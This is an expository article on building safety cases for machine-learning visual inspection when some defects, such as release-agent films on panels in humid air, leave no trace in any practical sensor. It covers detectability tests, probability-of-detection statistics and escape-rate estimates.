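# Certifying safety claims when no independent sensor can detect a failure mode

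## What an inspection system's safety claim rests on

A learned inspection system uses a model trained on examples to decide from sensor data, usually camera images, whether an item is acceptable. Factories use such systems to look for scratches, pores, missing parts and dirty surfaces. Where a missed defect could hurt someone, the manufacturer has to convince an assessor that the system is good enough, usually by comparing its decisions with the actual condition of the items. That comparison requires another way to determine the items' condition. For some kinds of defect, no production line has one, so the manufacturer lacks this evidence however well the system performs.

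The example throughout is an invented factory that moulds panels and glues them together. The moulds are coated with a release agent, which stops parts from sticking, and some of it can remain on a panel as a thin film that weakens the bond. So before gluing, a camera photographs each surface, and a vision model passes or rejects the panel. In humid air, a thin film looks like a clean surface. After gluing, no instrument on the line can measure the bond's strength.

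The factory is fictional, but manufacturers have long faced its problem. *Introduction to Recent Advances in Quality Assessment for Adhesive Bonding Technology* (Noeske, Leite Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2021) lists mould release agents among the contaminants that manufacturers record for surfaces they intend to bond. Stone (1986), in *Non-destructive Methods of Characterising the Strength of Adhesive-Bonded Joints*, concluded that composite parts should be checked for contamination before bonding, because the available tests revealed too little about adhesion afterwards. It is therefore sensible to place the camera before the gluing step.

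### From an image to a pass or a rejection

The model receives an image as a row of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A single high-definition frame holds more than six million of these numbers (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*), so engineers usually shrink the image or cut it up first. Training starts from pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is its label, here "clean" or "contaminated". The engineers assume that some unknown function f produced the labels, so that y = f(x), and they look for a function h that is close to f. They adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how far h's answers are from the labels. They also want h to give the right answer for images outside the training set.

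On the line, the model typically gives each new image a contamination score, and the system rejects the panel if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more films but also rejects more clean panels, so someone has to decide where to set it. The detection probability is the chance that an inspection flags a defect of a given type and size under stated conditions. An escape is a defective item that passes inspection.

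The assumption that y = f(x) holds only if the image determines the label. In humid air, a panel with a thin film and a clean panel can produce the same image, and then no function of the image can label both correctly, however much it is trained. The film is then a masked defect, meaning that it is present but something in the surroundings hides it, leaving no usable trace in the sensor data.

### What a safety case contains

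A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Standards and regulations require one in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control, among other industries. As Paterson and colleagues stress, the argument holds only in the stated context, so a case that is sound for dry air may not show that the system is safe on a wet day.

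Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, build a case from claims, arguments and evidence. Claims are assertions about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is factual, and arguments are the reasoning that connects it to the claim. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to support or refute directly with evidence, so the engineer divides it into sub-claims until each one is narrow enough.

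For the factory, the top claim might be that the glued panels carry their load in service at an acceptable risk. That claim would rest on a second, that few contaminated panels reach the gluing station, which would rest on a third, that the model flags contaminated panels with at least some stated probability. The evidence for the third claim would be a test report giving the number of panels and the number of correct decisions. The step from the report to the claim needs its own justification, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. They observe that outlines often omit side claims for brevity, but that a real case has to spell them out. In this factory, the side claim is that whoever scored the test knew which panels were contaminated, and it is the weak point of the whole case.

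An assessor looks for such weak points by collecting defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone that its makers say can fly safely in the current wind; the defeater is that there may be wind shear or turbulence higher up. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only give a reason to doubt it. Proof that the model passed a contaminated panel would rebut the claim that it catches every film. The objection that nobody could tell whether the panels that passed on humid days were clean undercuts the claim. A manufacturer can tolerate an undercutting defeater for years because nothing visibly goes wrong.

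*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the Assurance 2.0 method to advanced AI systems. Under this method, the team must either refute each doubt, called a defeater, with evidence or sustain it, and a sustained defeater forces a change to the argument or the system. Until the team does one or the other, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. Practice is often looser. Gohar and colleagues describe the recording of defeaters as ad hoc and inconsistent, so the doubt about humid days could easily be lost from the file.

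### Where the second source of truth does its work

Ground truth is the actual condition of the item, established by a method more reliable than the inspection being evaluated. The most convenient way to get it is with an independent sensor, an instrument separate from the inspection system that could reveal a defect the system missed. The manufacturer needs ground truth at three points in the system's life, and lacking it causes a different problem at each.

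People first supply the labels for training, mostly by hand, and they make mistakes. In their worked example of a road-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues propose to manage these mistakes by training the staff and checking a random sample of their work. This helps against carelessness but not against a masked film, because the labeller sees what looks like a clean panel and writes "clean", and the colleague who checks the label sees the same picture and agrees. The model then learns that this appearance means a clean surface, which is correct according to its training set.

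The second use is scoring the tests. Paterson and colleagues insist that the data for the final verification must be independent of development, so that nothing leaks from one into the other. A factory can meet this requirement, with a separate team and fresh panels, and still label its test panels by looking at images. Each masked film is then recorded as a clean panel that the model correctly passed. The reported detection probability therefore covers only the visible films, and nothing in the report shows how many masked films there were.

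Paterson and colleagues would test the road-sign detector by gradually adding artificial fog to existing pictures to find the density at which performance drops below the requirement. This works because the sign was plainly visible before they added the fog, so the label comes from the clear picture. The panel factory can do something similar in a laboratory by deliberately coating panels and photographing them in damp air. The correct labels are known because the factory prepared the panels. Such trials can supply much of what is missing from training and testing, provided that the prepared films resemble those that occur in production.

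They cannot replace ground truth in use. Paterson and colleagues call for continuous checks of the running system against its safety requirements, and for slower monitoring of changes in its surroundings that might make those requirements out of date. They cite a decision-support system for prostate cancer whose deployment revealed a hazard the designers had not listed, in which a positive diagnosis is correct but too little of the tissue is marked on the map. A person can notice that error by comparing the map with the tissue, but no such comparison is available for a film that escapes inspection. The factory's count of known escapes stays at zero whether the true number is zero or fifty, and the factory may first learn of an escape when a panel separates in service.

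### Three reasons for the same miss

When a bad panel is found, the record will show a contaminated surface and a pass regardless of the cause, but different causes require quite different responses.

Sometimes the defect was visible in the image and the model missed it. For instance, the film may have shown as a dull patch, but the training set had too few dull patches. This is an ordinary weakness of a learned system, and engineers know to collect more examples, correct the labels, or move the threshold. In the road-sign example, Paterson and colleagues find too few pictures with heavy rain and add synthetic ones.

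In other cases the camera image shows no trace of the defect, but another practical instrument would. For example, a camera cannot detect a pore inside an aluminium casting. According to *Automated Detection of hidden Damages and Impurities in Aluminum Die Casting Materials* (2023), the common ways to find one are X-ray imaging and guided ultrasonic waves, which travel along the part and change where they meet damage. Neither method is perfect, and such defects are hard to find by eye even in three-dimensional X-ray data. Still, the manufacturer has a second source of evidence whose errors it can study, and it can install the instrument on the production line or use it on samples to check the camera.

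The hard case for certification is a defect that neither the image nor any practical instrument reveals, and the discussion from here on concerns only that case. The humid-day film is such a defect if the description of the factory is right, but an assessor should not take that on trust, because a manufacturer with a mediocre model has an interest in calling its misses undetectable. The opposite mistake is just as serious, because a team that treats a masked defect as a training problem can spend years collecting photographs that do not help.

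### What makes an instrument impractical

"Practical" is a judgement about a particular production line at a particular date. The most stubborn obstacle is physical. Stone noted in 1986 that many non-destructive tests give some measure of cohesive strength, that of the glue itself, whereas the major concern is adhesive strength, the grip of the glue on the surface. The extreme case is the kissing bond, in which glue and part touch closely without adhering, leaving no gap for an instrument to detect. TWI's *Industrial Member Report Summary 929/2009* (2009) put the loss of strength at 80 to 90 per cent and stated that no conventional non-destructive technique could reliably detect such a bond. In *Extended Non-destructive Testing for the Bondline Quality Assessment of Aircraft Composite Structures* (2021), Malinowski, Wandowski and colleagues still judged the methods then in use neither sufficient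 nor reliable for certifying bonded aerospace structures.

Newer methods do respond to weak bonds, but trials by Malinowski and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of moving them from the laboratory to a production line. In one method, the operator glues a piezoelectric disc ten millimetres across onto a part and assesses the part's condition from the disc's electrical behaviour. The team tried this on 36 flat samples, some clean and some contaminated with release agent, moisture or fingerprints, and discarded seven results because the spectra had a different shape. A resonant frequency differed by 0.027 per cent between two clean samples, and it shifted by more than that in all the remaining contaminated samples. On curved samples, the clean ones differed by 1.71 per cent, and only three of six contaminated samples exceeded that difference. Both baselines are weak because each rests on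 only two clean samples. A factory would also have to glue a sensor to each panel and wait for a reading, so access, speed and cost count against the method even where the signal is good.

The remaining obstacle is that testing can damage the item. In the laser shock test, a short, powerful pulse sends shock waves through the part, which pull at the bond from inside. The operator sets the pulse to a percentage of the level that breaks a reference bond, so that it should open a weak bond but leave a sound one intact. Malinowski and colleagues report that the test worked well on flat samples and agreed with mechanical fracture tests, but that its original form could damage the far side of the part, which led to a version with a laser shot on each face. In slides about a similar Boeing test, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, notes that the test could harm the bond, depending on the strength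 and number of the pulses, and puts a question mark after "nondestructive". Pulling a pair of panels apart would show whether their bond was sound, but the factory could no longer sell them.

ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, calls a production process "special" when later measurement or non-destructive testing cannot fully verify the result. Noeske and colleagues include welding and bonding in this category. Fraunhofer IFAM's *Quality assurance standards for adhesive bonding technology and fiber composite technology* concludes that because nobody can test every bond for defects without destroying it, the manufacturer must control and document each step that leads to the bond. US rules for medical devices make a similar distinction. RAPS reported that, according to a Food and Drug Administration official, a manufacturer may verify an output that it can fully inspect,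 and validates the process when full inspection would mean destroying or using the product.

An assessor will therefore find the factory's situation partly familiar. The difference is that the special process depends on the vision model as one of its controls, and on humid days nobody can check that control either.

### The claim that the factory would like to make

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) adopts the ISO definition of a claim as a true-or-false statement about limits on the values of an unambiguously defined property, and about how uncertain those values are. If the factory's safety case says only that "the model detects contamination", it does not specify how thick a film the model must detect, how often, or in what air conditions. By contrast, Paterson and colleagues require their road-sign detector to find any stop sign on the planned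 path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

The factory could copy that form and claim a detection probability for films above a certain thickness in air below a certain humidity. Laboratory trials might well support that claim, but it would not cover the panels the factory glues on humid days. A clean surface also doesn't guarantee a strong bond. Noeske and colleagues cite a warning about this from Davis, an air-force scientist who traced many bond failures to ineffective processes as well as to contamination. This leaves open what the factory may claim about panels glued in humid air, and what it would have to add to the line before an assessor could accept the claim.

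## Testing whether a defect can be detected at all

Before the factory can claim anything about humid days, it has to show that the thin film is masked and that a better model would not let the camera detect it. Its engineers can test this in five steps. They list each combination of defect type and operating condition, obtain panels whose true state they know, test the system on each combination, try other instruments wherever it fails, and record the finding with a date for review. Interpreting a failure takes some statistics.

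### When no model can succeed

Consider only panels photographed in humid air. Let P₀(x) be the probability that a clean panel produces the image x, and P₁(x) the probability that a panel with a thin film produces it. The likelihood ratio is

ℓ(x) = P₁(x) / P₀(x).

An inspector updates the odds that a panel has a film by multiplying the earlier odds by ℓ(x). If clean and contaminated panels produce the same distribution of images, ℓ(x) is 1 for every image and the odds never change. For example, if one panel in a hundred has a film, each panel still has a one-in-a-hundred chance of having one after the camera photographs it. A larger model or more photographs can only bring the system closer to the best possible decision rule, which in this case does no better than ignoring the image.

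Usually the two distributions overlap without coinciding. The total variation distance, V = ½ Σ |P₁(x) − P₀(x)|, measures how far apart they are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no image in common. In a test with equal numbers of clean and contaminated panels, no classifier can be right more often than ½(1 + V). Hasegawa (2026), in *Thermodynamics of classifiers*, gives the lowest possible error, known as the Bayes error, for any mix of two classes with shares π₀ and π₁:

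lowest error = ½ − ½ Σ |π₀P₀(x) − π₁P₁(x)|.

If the distributions coincide and one panel in a hundred has a film, the lowest possible error rate is 1 per cent, which a system can achieve by passing every panel. Its test report would show 99 per cent accuracy even though it had never detected a film.

V also limits the detection probability. Any classifier rejects some set of images. The probability of that set under P₁ is the detection probability, its probability under P₀ is the false-alarm rate, and the two cannot differ by more than V. If V is 0.1 and the factory can reject at most 2 per cent of its clean panels, the system will detect at most 12 per cent of the contaminated ones. If V is 0, the system rejects contaminated panels as often as clean ones, and the factory can raise the detection probability only by scrapping more good panels. An assessor can therefore learn very little from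 a detection probability quoted without a false-alarm rate, which is why *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) allows comparisons between inspection methods only when their false-alarm rates are the same.

Nobody can simply calculate these limits for real photographs. According to *BOLT* (2025), the Bayes error is hard to compute for high-dimensional data even when the distributions are known, and an image has millions of dimensions. Estimates from samples can be badly wrong. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) reports a case where the estimated minimum error was higher than the error an existing vision model had achieved, which is impossible for a true minimum. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025), the accuracy of the estimators varied significantly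 with the test scenario and the number of features.

If a test on new panels shows that any classifier flags contaminated panels more often than clean ones, by more than chance would explain, then the distributions differ and the film is not completely masked. Failure by every classifier the engineers try is weaker evidence, because a better one might still exist. To make a convincing case from failures, they also need a physical reason why the image contains no evidence of the film.

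In X-ray inspection of welds, a very tight crack that is easy to detect can lose all contrast when tilted a few degrees relative to the beam, as Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*. But they also describe two images in which the contrast of a flaw was only 0.6 and 0.3 times the noise level, and people saw both flaws easily because several hundred pixels had shifted slightly in the same direction. An engineer who compared the pixels one at a time might have wrongly called both flaws undetectable.

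### Misses that better training could cure

A model's record of misses can look the same whether the model is weak or the defect is masked. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose AI models in *MMVIAD* on two-second videos in which a camera moves around an object that may have a crack, hole, scratch or similar defect. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged whether there was a defect in 69.3 per cent of the clips, and GPT-5.4 in 64.1 per cent. On a sample of the clips, three people with industrial inspection experience averaged 91.2 per cent, and five people without it averaged 87.3 per cent. The videos therefore contained evidence that the models failed to use. The clips are computer renderings, so the percentages may not carry over to a real production line.

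A gap like this can narrow within months. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model for about six hours, which raised its accuracy at detecting defects in unfamiliar types of object from 39.5 to 60.7 per cent. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because about 65 per cent of the clips in the whole dataset show a defect, so a model that called everything defective would score about 65 per cent. But the trained model also got better at marking when the defect was in view, and its score for overlap with the correct interval rose from 37.0 to 49.6.

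The panel factory should therefore begin with a cheap check, giving the humid-day images to its most experienced inspectors and the strongest models it can obtain without telling them which panels have films. If any of them can pick out the contaminated panels, the factory has a training problem. An assessor should not accept a claim of masking that rests on last year's model failing to detect the films.

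### Listing the combinations and preparing the panels

The list of combinations is a table with defect types down the side and conditions across the top. For the factory, the rows might distinguish films by thickness and by whether they cover the whole panel or end in a visible edge. The columns would cover humidity, temperature, lighting and panel colour. The engineers can test the extremes first and then find where between them detection fails, so they don't need to put the same effort into every cell.

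For each cell they need panels whose condition they know without relying on the camera. They can clean a batch thoroughly, apply a measured film to half of it, and photograph all the panels in the same air. To check that these films resemble the ones left by the mould, they should also photograph a few dozen production panels on humid days, glue them and pull them apart. They should then examine the broken surfaces, because a film is not the only cause of a weak bond.

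A third possibility is to simulate the defects. Xia and colleagues generated 105 cracks on a computer because making more than a hundred real ones at random places in a weld would have been extremely expensive. A simulation includes only the physics its developers put into it, so if they have not modelled the effect of moist air on a thin film, the simulated images cannot show that humid air hides the film.

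Preparation can also introduce clues that would be absent in production. If the engineers photograph the clean panels in the morning and the coated ones after lunch, a model may learn to recognise the afternoon light. They should photograph the panels in random order and handle both groups identically.

### The test with ice under de-icing fluid

Aviation regulators faced a similar question about ice on wings. After workers de-ice an aircraft, one of them checks for remaining ice, usually by looking, but de-icing fluid now covers any that is left. Manufacturers had proposed infrared cameras for this check, and regulators needed to know how well people did it before they could judge the cameras. *Human Visual and Tactile Ice Detection Capabilities under Aircraft Post Deicing Conditions* (Sierra, Bender and colleagues, 2006) reports the experiment that the FAA and Transport Canada ran in April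 2005.

Six professional de-icers from Montreal's airport took part, with six months to 20 years of experience. They worked in a chamber at −5°C and 92 per cent humidity, in light comparable to sunrise or sunset. Some panels were white, with a round patch of ice 0.2 to 0.8 mm thick with a tapered edge. Others were bare aluminium, with 0.5 or 1.0 mm of ice over the whole surface. Diluted de-icing fluid covered every panel, including those without ice.

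In each trial, one of two panels had ice on it, and the worker had to say which. He looked at one panel for three seconds from two metres away, turned away for seven seconds while an administrator swapped the panels, and then looked at the other for three seconds. Each worker did this 100 times for each ice thickness. In the touch trials, he could not see the panels and swiped each one once with his fingertips while wearing thick lined rubber gloves.

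This design, a two-alternative forced choice, separates the ability to detect ice from the willingness to report it. If the workers had judged single panels, a cautious worker would have reported ice more often and caught more of it without seeing any better. Caution doesn't help when exactly one of two panels has ice, because the worker has to choose the one that seems more likely to have it. If the panels look the same to him, he will be right half the time. A factory can test a vision model the same way, without first setting a rejection threshold, by checking whether the model gives the contaminated panel in each pair the higher score.

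Sierra and colleagues counted the ice as detectable if at least 75 per cent of judgements were correct. At 75 per cent, the average impressions made by iced and clean panels differ by about one standard deviation.

| Panel and method | Ice thickness (mm) | Average correct (%) | Lowest and highest worker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White with a patch, by sight | 0.20 | 59 | 47–69 |
| White with a patch, by sight | 0.35 | 46 | 33–70 |
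| White with a patch, by sight | 0.50 | 60 | 40–72 |
| White with a patch, by sight | 0.65 | 43 | 8–61 |
| White with a patch, by sight | 0.80 | 56 | 44–74 |
| Aluminium, fully covered, by sight | 0.50 | 40 | 12–72 |
| Aluminium, fully covered, by sight | 1.00 | 27 | 11–50 |
| Aluminium, fully covered, by touch | 0.50 | 99 | 97–100 |
| Aluminium, fully covered, by touch | 1.00 | 97 | 96–100 |

Every worker scored below 75 per cent by sight on every panel and at least 96 per cent by touch. According to the report's summary, people also could not see ice 1.2 mm thick when it covered a whole panel. That result deserves much less weight because it comes from a preparatory test in which one worker got 70 per cent of 50 trials right.

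The lowest scores show that some workers could tell the iced and clean panels apart. Someone who guesses 100 times will score between 40 and 60 about 95 per cent of the time, but one worker scored 8 per cent on a white panel, and four of the six scored below 30 on the aluminium with 1 mm of ice. A score of 8 is as strong a sign as a score of 92 that the worker could distinguish the panels, because the worker must have been choosing the wrong one repeatedly. The preparatory tests suggest how this might happen. After 10 or 15 honest attempts, the two participants settled on a panel that they recognised by a scratch or a piece of lint, and kept choosing it. The main experiment still showed the same two panels repeatedly within each block of trials, so the same habit may have distorted its scores.

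The visual results therefore show that these men could not reliably identify ice by sight in this setting. This is a serious finding for airlines, but it is weaker than a finding of masking. The panel factory can avoid the problem by preparing many pairs and showing each only once. If a model is right on 50 of 100 independent pairs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 58 per cent, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit. With 400 pairs and 200 right answers, the limit falls to about 54 per cent.

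Six participants is also a small sample for showing that nobody can do something. Even if 39 per cent of all de-icers could see this ice, a random group of six would include none of them about one time in twenty. Better inspectors may exist, since the two in the preparatory tests were lead de-icers and one chose correctly in all 50 trials with a 0.8 mm patch on white. Sierra and colleagues suggest that skill may explain the difference, or that their tighter controls removed accidental clues. Several workers also complained that they could not change their viewing angle or the lighting, as they would on a real wing.

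The touch results need far less statistical support. Six men were almost always right, which is enough to show that a gloved hand can detect ice under fluid, at least on flat, smooth panels.

### Detection probability and the size of the defect

For most inspections, a yes-or-no finding about detectability is too crude, because large defects are easier to find than small ones. Engineers therefore plot detection probability against size. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, did so for a neural network that looks for cracks in photographs. For each of 239 images they knew the crack's length, a, and whether the network had found it. They fitted the standard logistic formula for the probability of detection, POD:

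POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁h(a))).

Here h(a) is either the length or its logarithm, whichever fits better, and β₀ and β₁ are the values that make the recorded hits and misses most probable. Other values fit nearly as well, so Kompanets and colleagues also collected every pair that was not rejected at the 5 per cent level and drew the highest and lowest of the resulting curves.

An engineer can read a90, the defect size at which the probability of detection reaches 90 per cent, from a probability-of-detection curve. Because a90 is an estimate, engineers often use a90/95, its upper 95 per cent confidence bound, in safety work. A manufacturer can then state the smallest defect it expects to find reliably and design the part to survive any smaller one.

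The logistic curve rises towards 100 per cent as defects grow, and masking can make that false. Let m be the masked fraction, the share of all defects that are masked under stated operating conditions, and let f be the false-alarm rate. If films of every thickness are equally likely to be masked, the true curve is

POD(a) = (1 − m) × POD for visible films(a) + m × f.

With a masked fraction of 20 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the curve levels off at about 80 per cent, so the probability of detection never reaches 90 per cent at any film thickness and a90 does not exist. The fitted logistic curve cannot level off there, so the software would still return an a90, possibly far beyond the thickest film in the trial. If the factory ran its trial only in dry air, the error would be harder to notice. The curve would fit well and the confidence bound would be narrow, but neither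 would apply to humid days.

Size may also be the wrong variable to plot. Xia and colleagues had five inspectors examine each of their simulated weld images twice, and plotted the results against crack depth. Differences between flaws accounted for most of the variation, and differences between inspectors for less. A crack's width, tilt and position all affect its contrast, so two cracks of the same depth can look very different in an X-ray.

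Xia and colleagues distinguish misses caused by a lost signal from those caused by a lapse of attention. Repeated inspections help to tell them apart, because an inspector who overlooks a visible crack may well find it the next time, whereas a crack with no contrast will be missed every time. A deep crack that went unreported in all ten inspections would be worth investigating. The factory can address this by drawing a separate curve for each set of conditions in its table and giving no a90 for a set whose curve levels off too low.

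### How a test set can hide the problem

These calculations all depend on knowing which test items were defective. Kompanets and colleagues knew the lengths of their cracks because bridge inspectors had found them and marked them on the steel, and the researchers picked images in which the marks could be read. The test therefore contains no cracks that the inspectors had missed, and the marks may have made the cracks easier for the network to find. Both limitations apply to their finding that the network outperforms published estimates for conventional inspection on cracks shorter than 150 mm.

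Labels can be wrong even when inspectors have looked at every item. Zheng, Fu and Chen (2025), in *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors*, trained a system on sensor coatings that people had labelled "good". Many of its apparent false alarms were real defects that the inspectors had overlooked. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the good items, so the number of overlooked defects is uncertain. Of 96 sensors labelled defective, the system missed six, mainly because heat damage had barely changed the coating's appearance or the defect was close to the edge.

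The labelling errors in that study were discovered because the system detected something the people had missed. With a masked film, the system would detect no more than they did, so the errors would stay hidden.

Image processing can also remove evidence of a defect. Many inspection systems sharpen an image, remove noise or increase its resolution before the detector receives it. These steps may help a particular detector, but they cannot increase V because they use only the original image. They can reduce V by smoothing away the few pixels that distinguish a defective item from a sound one.

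In *SafeRestore*, Yang and Wang (2026) used 4,591 electron-microscope images to study the risk that restoring an image removes evidence of a defect. Their system chose between the unprocessed image and five restored versions, or sent the case to a person. They recorded a loss of evidence whenever the detector found less than a quarter of a defect's pixels, and aimed to keep such losses below 15 per cent. The rate was between 81.1 and 90.3 per cent on defect shapes they had set aside for a separate check. Yang and Wang note that this does not prove the restoration deleted the defects, because a weak detector can also miss them in the unprocessed image.

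An earlier study by the same authors compared reconstruction methods more directly. One learned method produced images closer to the originals than the other learned methods did, but the detector found fewer defect pixels in them than in images produced by bicubic interpolation, a simple formula for filling in missing pixels. A small defect occupies so little of an image that losing it hardly affects an average similarity score.

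Monitor settings can hide a defect that an X-ray detector has recorded. The detectors that Xia and colleagues describe distinguish about 65,000 levels of grey, while a monitor shows 256, so someone has to choose which part of the range to display. In their example, a setting that suits one weld thickness hides a crack at another thickness. If the person who labels the image and the model that inspects it both use the image converted with that setting, both will miss the crack, and the model's output will match the label.

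The factory should therefore store the camera's original data and run the whole test on it as well as on the processed images. If the film can be found only in the original data, the defect is not masked, and the engineers can fix the problem by changing or removing the processing.

### Trying other instruments and recording the result

When a combination still fails, the easiest thing to try is often moving the same camera. *Multi-View Camera Perception System for Variant-Aware Autonomous Vehicle Inspection and Defect Detection* (Kulkarni, Jha and Kachhoria, 2025) describes a system that inspects cars with eleven cameras. Single views found between 20 and 60 per cent of the defects, and the full system found 86.5 per cent. Most of that gain probably came from covering more of the car, since a camera at the front cannot see a dent at the back. The gain would be smaller for a flat panel already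 fully in view, but a different angle or lamp could still make a film visible. The engineers should also find out whether they can remove the cause of the masking, for example by drying the air around the panel before photographing it.

The engineers should next test instruments that respond to a different property, as the de-icers' hands did. These tests should use the same panels and the same allowance for false alarms. The engineers also need enough clean panels to measure normal variation. The trials by Malinowski and colleagues did not have enough.

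A method that works in a trial may still be impractical. Checking a wing by touch is slow, exposes hands to the cold, is sometimes done with engines running, and reaches only as far as the worker's arm. Some aircraft types already require it. Before the 2005 experiment, there was little evidence about how well it worked. A study for Canada's Transportation Development Centre found no applicable documentation on its performance and described substantial difficulties in measuring it under winter conditions. Remote sensors may do better than the eye. An undated article, *Aircraft Ice Detection Standard*, reports that a prototype sensor was much better than experienced de-icers at finding patches of ice on a wing, but this second-hand account is much weaker evidence than the tables in Sierra and colleagues' report.

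If no practical instrument detects the defect, the engineers record exactly what they tried. The factory's entry might read: "We tested release-agent film up to the stated thickness, covering the whole panel, at relative humidity above 70 per cent. The model chose correctly in 203 of 400 independent pairs, with an upper confidence limit of 55 per cent. We tested both original and processed images. Two further camera angles and an infrared camera also failed." The entry should also give the physical explanation for the missing evidence, the software version, the settings of each instrument, and the name of the person who accepted the finding.

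The engineers should set the review date by how quickly the relevant technology changes, and twelve months may be too long for the vision model. A new camera, release agent or panel colour should trigger an immediate review, since each changes the images the finding is based on. The engineers can run new models on the stored images within a day, but to try a new instrument they need to have kept some of the prepared panels or the recipe for making them.

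## Calculating the risk from undetectable defects

Once the engineers have shown that humid air can mask a thin film, the assessor will want to know how many contaminated panels reach the gluing station as a result. That number depends on three quantities. The defect rate p is the share of panels with a film. The masked fraction m is the share of those films that are masked. From here on, the detection probability d is the chance that the system flags a visible film.

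A contaminated panel escapes if its film is masked, which has probability m, or if its film is visible and the system misses it, which has probability (1 − m)(1 − d). Hence

escape rate per panel = p[m + (1 − m)(1 − d)].

Suppose that one panel in 1,000 has a film, that 2 per cent of films are masked, and that the system catches 99 per cent of the visible ones. Among a million panels, 1,000 have films. Twenty of these are masked, and all of them escape. The system also misses 1 per cent of the other 980, or 9.8 panels, for a total of 29.8 escapes per million.

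If the factory buys a better model and d rises to 99.9 per cent, the system misses a tenth as many visible films. The total falls by less than a third, to 21.0 per million, because the 20 masked films still get through, as they would even with a perfect model. Halving the defect rate instead, perhaps by cleaning the moulds more often, would cut the total to 14.9 per million with the old model.

The larger the masked fraction, the less a better model helps. With p held at one in 1,000, the escapes per million panels are:

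| Masked fraction | d = 99% | d = 99.9% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 1% | 19.9 | 11.0 | 45% |
| 2% | 29.8 | 21.0 | 30% |
| 5% | 59.5 | 51.0 | 14% |
| 10% | 109.0 | 100.9 | 7% |

At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the system would by chance also reject an average of 0.4 of the 20 panels with masked films. The formula leaves this out, so it slightly overestimates the risk.

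A yearly average can also hide periods of higher risk. Suppose a tenth of the panels go through on humid days, and humid air masks a fifth of the films while dry air masks none. The masked fraction over the year is still 2 per cent, but the escape rate is 10 per million on dry days and 208 per million on humid days. A customer whose panels all came from a humid week faces the higher rate, so the safety case should give both.

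If the factory makes 200,000 panels a year, about six defective panels escape detection, and four of those have masked films. The risk of injury is lower than the escape rate, because a weak bond may hold for the life of the product and a panel may separate without hurting anyone. The engineers multiply the escape rate by the probability that a weak bond fails and the probability that a separated panel injures someone, provided they have evidence for both.

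### Why the rejected panels do not reveal the defect rate

The number of panels the system rejects is a poor guide to p, because it includes false alarms. In the example, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the system rejects about 21,000 panels per million, of which only 970 have films. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) gives the same warning for disease, where the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common the disease is.

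The factory can do better by examining every rejected panel and counting the real films. It would find 970 per million and, knowing that d is 99 per cent, calculate a rate of 980 per million, but this includes only the visible films. The inspection records would be identical if half of all films were masked and the true defect rate were 1,960 per million, but 990 contaminated panels per million would then escape instead of 29.8.

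Medicine has a similar problem, because doctors usually apply the confirming test only to people who have already tested positive (Walter, *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*). To learn anything about m, the factory has to examine panels that passed.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the factory has shipped 100,000 panels and no customer has reported a failure. If every escape came to light, the chance of receiving no reports would be (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the escape rate and n is the number of panels shipped. This chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons use 3/n as the 95 per cent upper limit on the risk of a complication they have not yet seen, provided n is above 30. For the factory,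 this limit would be 30 escapes per million panels.

That calculation assumes that someone notices every escape. If the chance of noticing one is q, the probability of a clean record becomes (1 − rq)ⁿ, and the upper limit rises to about 3/(nq). Epidemiologists make the same correction when they test animals or people for an infection and find none. In *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection*, the sensitivity of the diagnostic test takes the place of q.

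For bonded panels, q could easily be small. Perhaps a quarter of the contaminated panels separate during the period the record covers, customers report 40 per cent of those, and investigators trace half of the reported failures to a film. Multiplying these gives a q of 5 per cent, which raises the upper limit to 600 per million, 20 times the naive figure.

A factory with the example's true rate of 29.8 per million would have about three escapes among its 100,000 panels, and at this q it would still have a clean record 86 per cent of the time. At ten times that true rate, it would have a clean record 23 per cent of the time.

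At a q of 3 per cent, the limit reaches 1,000 per million, which is the whole defect rate, so the clean record is compatible with every contaminated panel having escaped. As q approaches zero, the limit grows without bound. When q is zero, the record would be clean whatever the escape rate, so shipping another million panels would not help to bound that rate.

*Missing data as data* illustrates the point with burglaries. If 99 per cent of a city's residents report that they had none, burglary is probably rare there, but the same report from only 10 per cent is much weaker evidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a drug trial reports no harm, reviewers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long.

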